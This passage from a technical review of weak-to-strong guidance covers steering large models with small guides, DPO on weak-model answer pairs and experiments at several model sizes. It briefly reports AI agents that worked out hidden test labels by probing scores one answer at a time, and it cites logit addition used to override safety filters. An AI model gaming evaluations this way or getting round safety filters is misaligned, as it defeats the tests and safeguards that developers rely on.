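They hypothesize that the model learns from the difference between the two answers, even when neither is as good as what it could write itself. Imitating the better answer doesn't work. In an earlier test with answers from older, weaker models, an 8B Llama model fell from 63.9% to 56.1% when it imitated the preferred answers, but rose slightly to 64.5% when it learned from the pairs. Learning from pairs differs from imitation in the same way the log-ratio does, except that it compares answers in the training data instead of two sets of probabilities.

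A toy experiment shows that training on preference pairs can push a model's behavior too far. Geng and colleagues trained a 3B model, which normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer, to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two. It then averaged 81 headings per answer, turning nearly every word into a heading, because the pairs favored more headings without setting a limit.

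Labelling by size is noisy, but the noise did little harm. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the labels, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave about the same score, 62.9%. The larger model only has to be better on average, but by a large enough margin. Results improved as the gap in quality grew, up to about 0.55 on a five-point scale. Two sets of pairs lowered the 8B model's score, and in both, a 72B model's answers were preferred to those of a 14B or 32B model. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO lowered the probability of rejected answers that were much better than the 8B model's own.

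They also prove a version of the result for a simple classifier. Let c, r and s measure how closely the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student match the correct rule, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With suitable training in enough dimensions, the student very probably improves if:

(c − r) · (1 − s²) > s · overlap

The overlap is positive when the difference between the teachers' errors points the same way as the student's own errors. With teachers that are right 60% and 53% of the time (c = 0.3, r = 0.1), a student that is right 80% of the time (s = 0.8) improves if the overlap is below 0.09. For a student that is right 90% of the time (s = 0.95), the limit is about 0.02. In the theorem, randomly chosen teachers meet the condition easily because unrelated errors rarely line up in many dimensions. Language models' errors are related, so a shared error matters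 more the better the target already is.

### Choosing between steering and training

| Situation | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| No access to the target's weights | Steering, or best-of-N if the service returns only text |
| Still comparing guides, or few answers to write | Steering |
| Many answers to write, and a verifier exists | IT-RFT |
| Many answers to write, no verifier | Direct-OPD with short training answers, or W2S-OPD |
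| No tuned guide, but two small models of clearly different quality | DPO on pairs of their answers |
| Guidance must be adjustable or removable | Steering |

All of the training methods require access to the large model's weights. If the weights are available, whether training saves time depends on how much the model will be used. At the speeds Yang and colleagues measured for their 4B target on one graphics card, steering adds about four minutes per million tokens. If IT-RFT's training ran on the same kind of card, its 14.8 GPU-hours would equal the time added by steering roughly 220 million tokens, or 220,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each. A busy service would generate that many tokens quickly, but a research project might never do so.

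Having a verifier matters more than which on-policy method is used, since the methods' scores differ by a few points at most. Without a verifier, training puts the guide's systematic errors into the target's weights, so it is sensible to steer the target first, have people grade a sample of its answers, and train only if the answers are good enough.

Steering's clearest advantage over training is that it is easier to undo. A developer can switch a guide off, lower λ or swap in a corrected guide between requests. After training, the only clean way to undo the change is to restore a saved copy of the old weights, which also discards any other training done since. Steering's slower answers are therefore worth accepting if the preference is likely to change, or if the guide is new and its errors are not yet known.

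## Testing whether guidance still works as the large model grows

A guide is worth more if it still helps after the developer moves to a larger target. The claim that guidance "scales" can mean any of three things:

- The guide stays the same while the target grows.
- The guide and the target grow together.
- Both stay the same while the search grows, for example from 16 drafts to 256.

The evidence is clearest on whether more search helps. Aouad and colleagues found that the benefit levels off once search has used all the information in the guide's preference data, and the same curve fit their results when they enlarged the guide from 0.6B to 4B parameters. Answering the other two questions requires experiments at several model sizes, and few exist.

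### Fixed guides and growing guides

*RAST* has the most useful set of comparisons. It steered Qwen2.5 target models of three sizes with pairs of small models tuned by reinforcement learning on mathematics, always with λ = 1. The table gives average scores over its six mathematics tests.

| Target | Alone | 1.5B guide | 7B guide | 14B guide | Tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 39.6% | 44.5% | – | – | 50.9% |
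| 14B | 43.3% | 47.1% | 52.0% | – | 53.5% |
| 32B | 45.3% | 49.3% | 53.7% | 56.2% | 58.8% |

The 7B guide added about as much to the 32B target (8.4 points) as to the 14B target (8.7 points). But the 32B model had more to gain from direct tuning, so the guide's share of that gain fell from 85% to 62%. With the 1.5B guide, the share fell from 43% to 37% to 30% as the target grew. The share fell much less when the guide grew too. A 14B guide achieved 81% of the gain on the 32B target, close to the 85% that the 7B guide achieved on the 14B target. Yang and colleagues' 1.7B guide likewise added less to a 14B target than to a 4B one.

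The last column also shows what the 7B and 14B guides score on their own. The 7B guide scores 50.9% alone, only 1.1 points below the 14B target it steers and 2.8 points below the 32B target. Someone who wanted mathematics answers could run the small model by itself and get most of the benefit with much less computation.

Two features of the experiment make these figures harder to interpret. The unsteered targets gave one answer per problem, always taking the most probable token, while the other scores average 32 sampled answers. The 32B target's 3.3% baseline on AIME 2024 is therefore one correct answer out of 30. The 1.5B guide also ran with a different prompt from the one used in its training, which probably weakened it at every target size.

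### ThinkLogit

In the main test of their method, ThinkLogit, Zhang and colleagues used a 1.5B guide to steer a 32B target, a much larger size ratio. The last two columns show 32B models that other developers tuned directly, one on about 1,000 worked solutions and the other on about 800,000.

| Test | Guide alone | Target alone | Steered | Tuned on 1,000 | Tuned on 800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
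| AIME 2024 | 16.2% | 14.6% | 22.5% | 32.9% | 45.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8% | 8.3% | 19.2% | 25.4% | 35.0% |
| AMC 2023 | 51.2% | 57.2% | 62.2% | 70.0% | 76.9% |
| MATH, hardest level | 47.5% | 44.7% | 55.3% | 72.2% | 72.7% |
| Graduate-level science | 28.9% | 36.9% | 41.8% | 51.9% | 55.6% |
| Code | 36.2% | 48.3% | 54.1% | 58.0% | 75.4% |
| Average | 33.1% | 35.0% | 42.5% | 51.7% | 60.2% |

The steered target beat both the guide and the unsteered target on every test, though by only 0.4 points on AIME 2025. It closed 45% of the gap to the first tuned model and 30% of the gap to the second. The second is the fairer comparison because that model and the guide were both trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1.

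The method still worked when the target was much larger than the guide. The same guide also improved Llama-3.3-70B, which is about 47 times its size and comes from another model family. In another test, a 1.5B guide tuned by reinforcement learning, which scored 30.0% on AIME 2024, raised a 32B target from 45.8% to 47.5%. Here a weaker model improved a stronger one, as weak-to-strong steering requires, but the gain amounts to four more correct answers out of 240.

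A larger guide helped much more. With a 7B guide, the original 32B target scored 35.8% on AIME 2024. Zhang and colleagues don't report the 7B guide's own score, but Feng and colleagues measured what appears to be the same model at 56.7% on that exam. Although their test settings differed, the 7B guide may well have scored higher on its own than the target did with its guidance.

### What to compare

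A test at each target size needs five comparisons:

| Compare the steered target with | To find out |
|---|---|
| The target alone | Whether guidance helps at all |
| The target alone, with equal compute | Whether extra attempts would help as much |
| The tuned small model alone | Whether the large model contributes anything |
| The target with a fixed token bias | Whether the gain requires any judgement |
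| The directly tuned target, if one exists | How much improvement is left |

No single comparison can replace the others. Li and Cai prove that none of three results for a trained student implies another: beating the combined weak supervisors, beating the best single supervisor, and matching a student trained on correct labels.

A comparison at equal compute has to account for the length of the answers. ThinkLogit's two small models add only about 9% to the 32B target's weights, but they also make it write much longer answers. If steered answers are three times as long, the unguided target should get three attempts and a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues checked that length alone wasn't responsible for the improvement. When they made an unguided model continue by inserting "Wait" where it would have stopped, it repeated itself and its accuracy didn't improve further.

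The choice of models and tasks can create or hide a trend. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), which compared software for running small AI agents, found a clear trend with size within the Qwen family but not across its full set of models. It recommends testing at least two model families at every size, using tasks that the largest model hasn't mastered, and avoiding baselines that fail at every size. Some prompts should also differ from the guide's training data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), training on weak labels left the strong model worse than its weak teacher on 11 of 19 kinds of corrupted image.

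If neither people nor a reliable automatic check can grade the answers, the grader should be independent of the guide. Hu and colleagues trained their guide on one reward model's scores and graded the answers with another, which is better than reusing the first. But both reward models came from the same series, so they could share errors. The final test set should also not be used during development. When Wen and colleagues allowed AI agents unlimited submissions, the agents worked out test labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score.

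### Repaired answers, spoiled answers and the gap recovered

Suppose a target answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. The guide repairs 180 of its 400 wrong answers and spoils 40 of its 600 right ones, so the steered score is 74%. If direct tuning would reach 80%, then:

gap recovered = (74 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 70%

The two counts matter because a larger target has fewer answers to repair and more to spoil. Let a be the target's accuracy, r the share of wrong answers that the guide repairs and s the share of right answers that it spoils:

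gain = (1 − a) · r − a · s

In the example, r is 45% and s is about 6.7%. If a larger target were 90% accurate and both rates stayed the same, the guide would repair 45 answers and spoil 60 per 1,000 questions, so steering would lower its accuracy. The break-even accuracy is r / (r + s), or 87%. In practice, both rates will probably fall. A larger target should keep more of its right answers, but its remaining mistakes will be harder to repair. Whether guidance still helps depends on which rate falls faster, which the overall score can't show.

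The share of the gap recovered is also unreliable when the gap is small, and the gap tends to shrink as models grow. *Large Decision Models* (2026) tuned five Qwen3.5 models to choose among options, with one training run for each. Tuning added 15.8 points to accuracy at 0.8B but only 2.3 points at 27B, from 84.3% to 86.6%. If steering raised the 27B model's accuracy to 85.9%, a gain of 1.6 points, it would also have recovered 70% of the gap.

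The two figures of 70% would differ greatly in reliability. With 180 repaired and 40 spoiled answers, the margin of error on the gain is about 2.8 points, so the recovery could plausibly be between 56% and 84%. In the 27B case, a gain of 1.6 points might come from 56 repaired and 40 spoiled answers out of 1,000. The margin of error is then about 1.9 points, and the recovery could be between −14% and 153%. Uncertainty about the tuned model's score would widen both ranges. *RAST* reports a recovery of 123% for its 14B target on AIME 2024, where the whole gap was about two problems. It is safer to report the points gained at every size and omit the recovery where the gap is not much larger than the margin of error.

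### A control that needs no judgement

Some of what looks like guidance may be a general preference for certain words. In *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) measured how large an effect such a preference can have. They learned one number for each token in the vocabulary and added the same numbers to a frozen model's logits at every step, regardless of the prompt or the text so far.

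The bias raised an 8B Llama model's score on 5,000 competition mathematics problems from 30.3% to 33.1%. The model's score on graduate-level science rose from 22.2% to 28.9%, but that is only three more correct answers out of 45. The bias made the model more likely to produce mathematical formatting, digits, phrases that open a solution and a marker for stopping. It made the model less likely to restate the question or drift into a tutorial. It could not help the model choose a theorem, because it was the same for every problem.

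A fixed bias can match full tuning only if tuning changes each token's logit by the same amount in every context, apart from a constant added to all logits, which softmax cancels. Suppose tuning raises the logit of "Therefore" by 1 after a finished derivation and lowers it by 1 after an unfinished one. If the two contexts are equally common, the average change is zero, so a fixed bias set to that average captures neither change.

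A control for steering can replace the guide with a fixed list of token adjustments. Each adjustment is the guide's log-ratio for that token, averaged over many positions in the target's answers. The same list is added at every step, with its strength tuned separately. If the target scores 60% alone, 66% with the fixed list and 74% with the guide, then the list reproduces 6 points of the guide's 14-point gain without using the context. The control should also include an adjustable temperature, a number that divides all the logits and so makes the token probabilities more or less concentrated.

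The control is especially important for guides tuned on preferences. *Less Loss, Fixed Weights* (2026) measured how much worse models predicted text after tuning, and how much of that change a temperature adjustment and a fixed token correction could undo. Together they undid 34% of the change in a 7B model tuned with DPO, but only about 1% in a 7B model tuned on mathematics. Most of the 34% depended on the temperature adjustment, since the token correction alone undid less than 4%.

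### A noise test at every size

Chowdhury, Luo, Xu and their colleagues measured how label noise affects the small model that learns from it. To see what noise does to a steered target, and whether the effect changes as the target grows, a developer can train five guides on the same preference pairs:

- Four guides learn from labels with 0%, 10%, 20% and 30% random flips.
- The fifth learns from a systematic bias. The developer takes pairs in which the shorter answer is better and reverses their labels until 20% of all labels are wrong. This guide then has the same error rate as the one with 20% random flips.

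Three training runs of each guide would show how much the results vary by chance. That makes 15 runs, but all of them are small, and every guide can steer every target that shares its vocabulary. The two kinds of noise predict different results:

| Measurement | Random flips | Bias towards length |
|---|---|---|
| Best guidance strength | Rises with the flip rate | Falls |
| Effect of more preference pairs | Repairs much of the damage | Changes little |
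| Spoiled answers | Scattered | Mostly where the shorter answer is better |
| Larger targets | Little extra harm once λ is retuned | Depends on whether they also favour length |

Random flips shrink the guide's log-ratios, so restoring a true margin of 2 would take a λ of about 1.4 at a 10% flip rate, 2.0 at 20% and 3.2 at 30%. Raising λ probably won't fully correct for the flips at 30%, because a value that high also magnifies the guide's random errors.

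The developer has to retune λ for each pair of guide and target, or the test will show a false trend. Suppose a small target prefers a wrong answer by 0.8 in log-probability and a larger one prefers it by 1.5. At λ = 1, a clean guide with a margin of 2 corrects both. A guide with 20% of its labels flipped has a margin of only 0.99, so it corrects only the small target. Noise would then seem to harm larger models more, but doubling λ lets the noisy guide correct both targets.

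Retuning λ doesn't remove a systematic bias, since a higher λ strengthens the bias along with the rest of the guidance. If a larger target assigns higher probability to its good short answers, the biased guide will spoil fewer of them. If the target also favors longer answers, the guide will reinforce its mistakes, and Goel and colleagues found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more accurate. A spoil rate that stays flat or rises with target size would therefore suggest that the guide and target share errors.

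### Scaling laws and large size ratios

Training on weak labels has some theoretical support. A scaling law describes how error falls with the number of examples n, often as n^(−γ). If n grows 10,000-fold, the error falls 10-fold when γ is 0.25 and 100-fold when γ is 0.5. For linear regression without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), Ildiz and colleagues proved in 2025 that a teacher's labels can lower a student's error but can't improve γ.

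Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, show that γ can improve in a richer model, which has random nonlinear features and a penalty on large weights. The result depends on the teacher:

- If the teacher is optimally tuned, the student can't improve γ.
- If noise in the training data causes most of the teacher's error, the student can always improve γ with a suitable penalty and number of features.
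- If most of the error comes from a teacher that is too simple or too heavily penalised, the student can improve γ in some cases.

The student can reach the best possible γ even when the teacher's error has stopped falling. But the improvement always depends on an imperfectly tuned teacher, and tuning the teacher properly may be easier. These results also apply only to a student that trains, so they don't predict how a fixed guide will affect a larger frozen target.

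*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues that an intermediate number of weak labels works best. It cites experiments by Busbridge and colleagues (2025) in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage over its teacher, even when the student had far more capacity.

Training experiments also suggest that the size ratio matters. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a 7B teacher improved a 7B student much more than a 1.5B teacher did. When the student was roughly twice the teacher's size, a 7B student gained more from a 3B teacher than a 3B student gained from a 1.5B teacher. This matches the grid in *RAST*, where guidance held up best when both models grew.

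The sharpest drop came in Wen and colleagues' production test. A method that had recovered 0.78 of the gap between a 0.5B teacher and a 4B student, a pair chosen partly because its gap was large, made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 4. The method relies on the strong model's own preference between two answers, and on production data this preference was too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of asking the model for its preference would help, so the failure may not be due to the model's size.

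### Does guidance only bring out what the target could already do?

There is good evidence that tuning mostly draws out abilities a model already has. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 school arithmetic problems that a 1.5B model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the model from before reinforcement learning solved all 29. *RAST* fed solutions written by tuned models to their untuned versions, one token at a time. The untuned model's first choice for the next token matched the solution more than 95% of the time at every size tested. If tuning adds so little that is new, a small model's log-ratio is unlikely to add more.

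The issue is not settled. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a rival view, that long training on unfamiliar tasks can lead a model to solutions it could not reach before. ThinkLogit's results give that view some support. Given 16 attempts at each AIME 2025 problem, the target solved about five more problems (about 17 percentage points) when steered by the preference-tuned guide than it did alone.

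However, sixteen attempts are too few to prove that the target lacked the ability. A target with a 1% chance of solving a problem will usually fail all 16 attempts, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256. A developer can check this by running the unguided target several hundred times on each question that it answered correctly only with guidance. This works only for open-ended questions, because 16 random guesses at a multiple-choice question with four options will almost always include the right answer.

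For alignment, bringing out existing abilities may be enough. A model that can already write secure code, or admit that it doesn't know something, only has to do so reliably. Guidance that made it admit uncertainty in 95% of appropriate cases, up from 5%, would be a large improvement without adding any new ability. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) cites earlier work in which reasoning kept improving with more data, while formatting and style stopped improving after as few as 100 examples. Such habits may be easy for a small model to learn and pass on.

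This reply is convincing when the guide can recognise the behaviour it is meant to promote, but much weaker when the target's work is too complex for the guide to assess. A large model may be able to write both an honest and a misleading summary of a complex program, and a guide that can't follow the program has no sound basis for preferring the honest one. Guidance can also bring out abilities that developers have tried to suppress, and Zhang and colleagues cite work that used logit addition to override safety filters.

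The test should therefore count repaired answers separately for questions that the guide gets right alone and questions that it gets wrong. When the guide gets the question right alone, the repair could come from its own knowledge. Repairs on questions the guide gets wrong, like the polynomial problem that ThinkLogit solved after both models had failed alone, are better evidence that a weak model can help a stronger one with problems the weak model can't solve. If the number of these repairs doesn't fall as the target grows, that would be a stronger reason to believe guidance still works than a rising average score.
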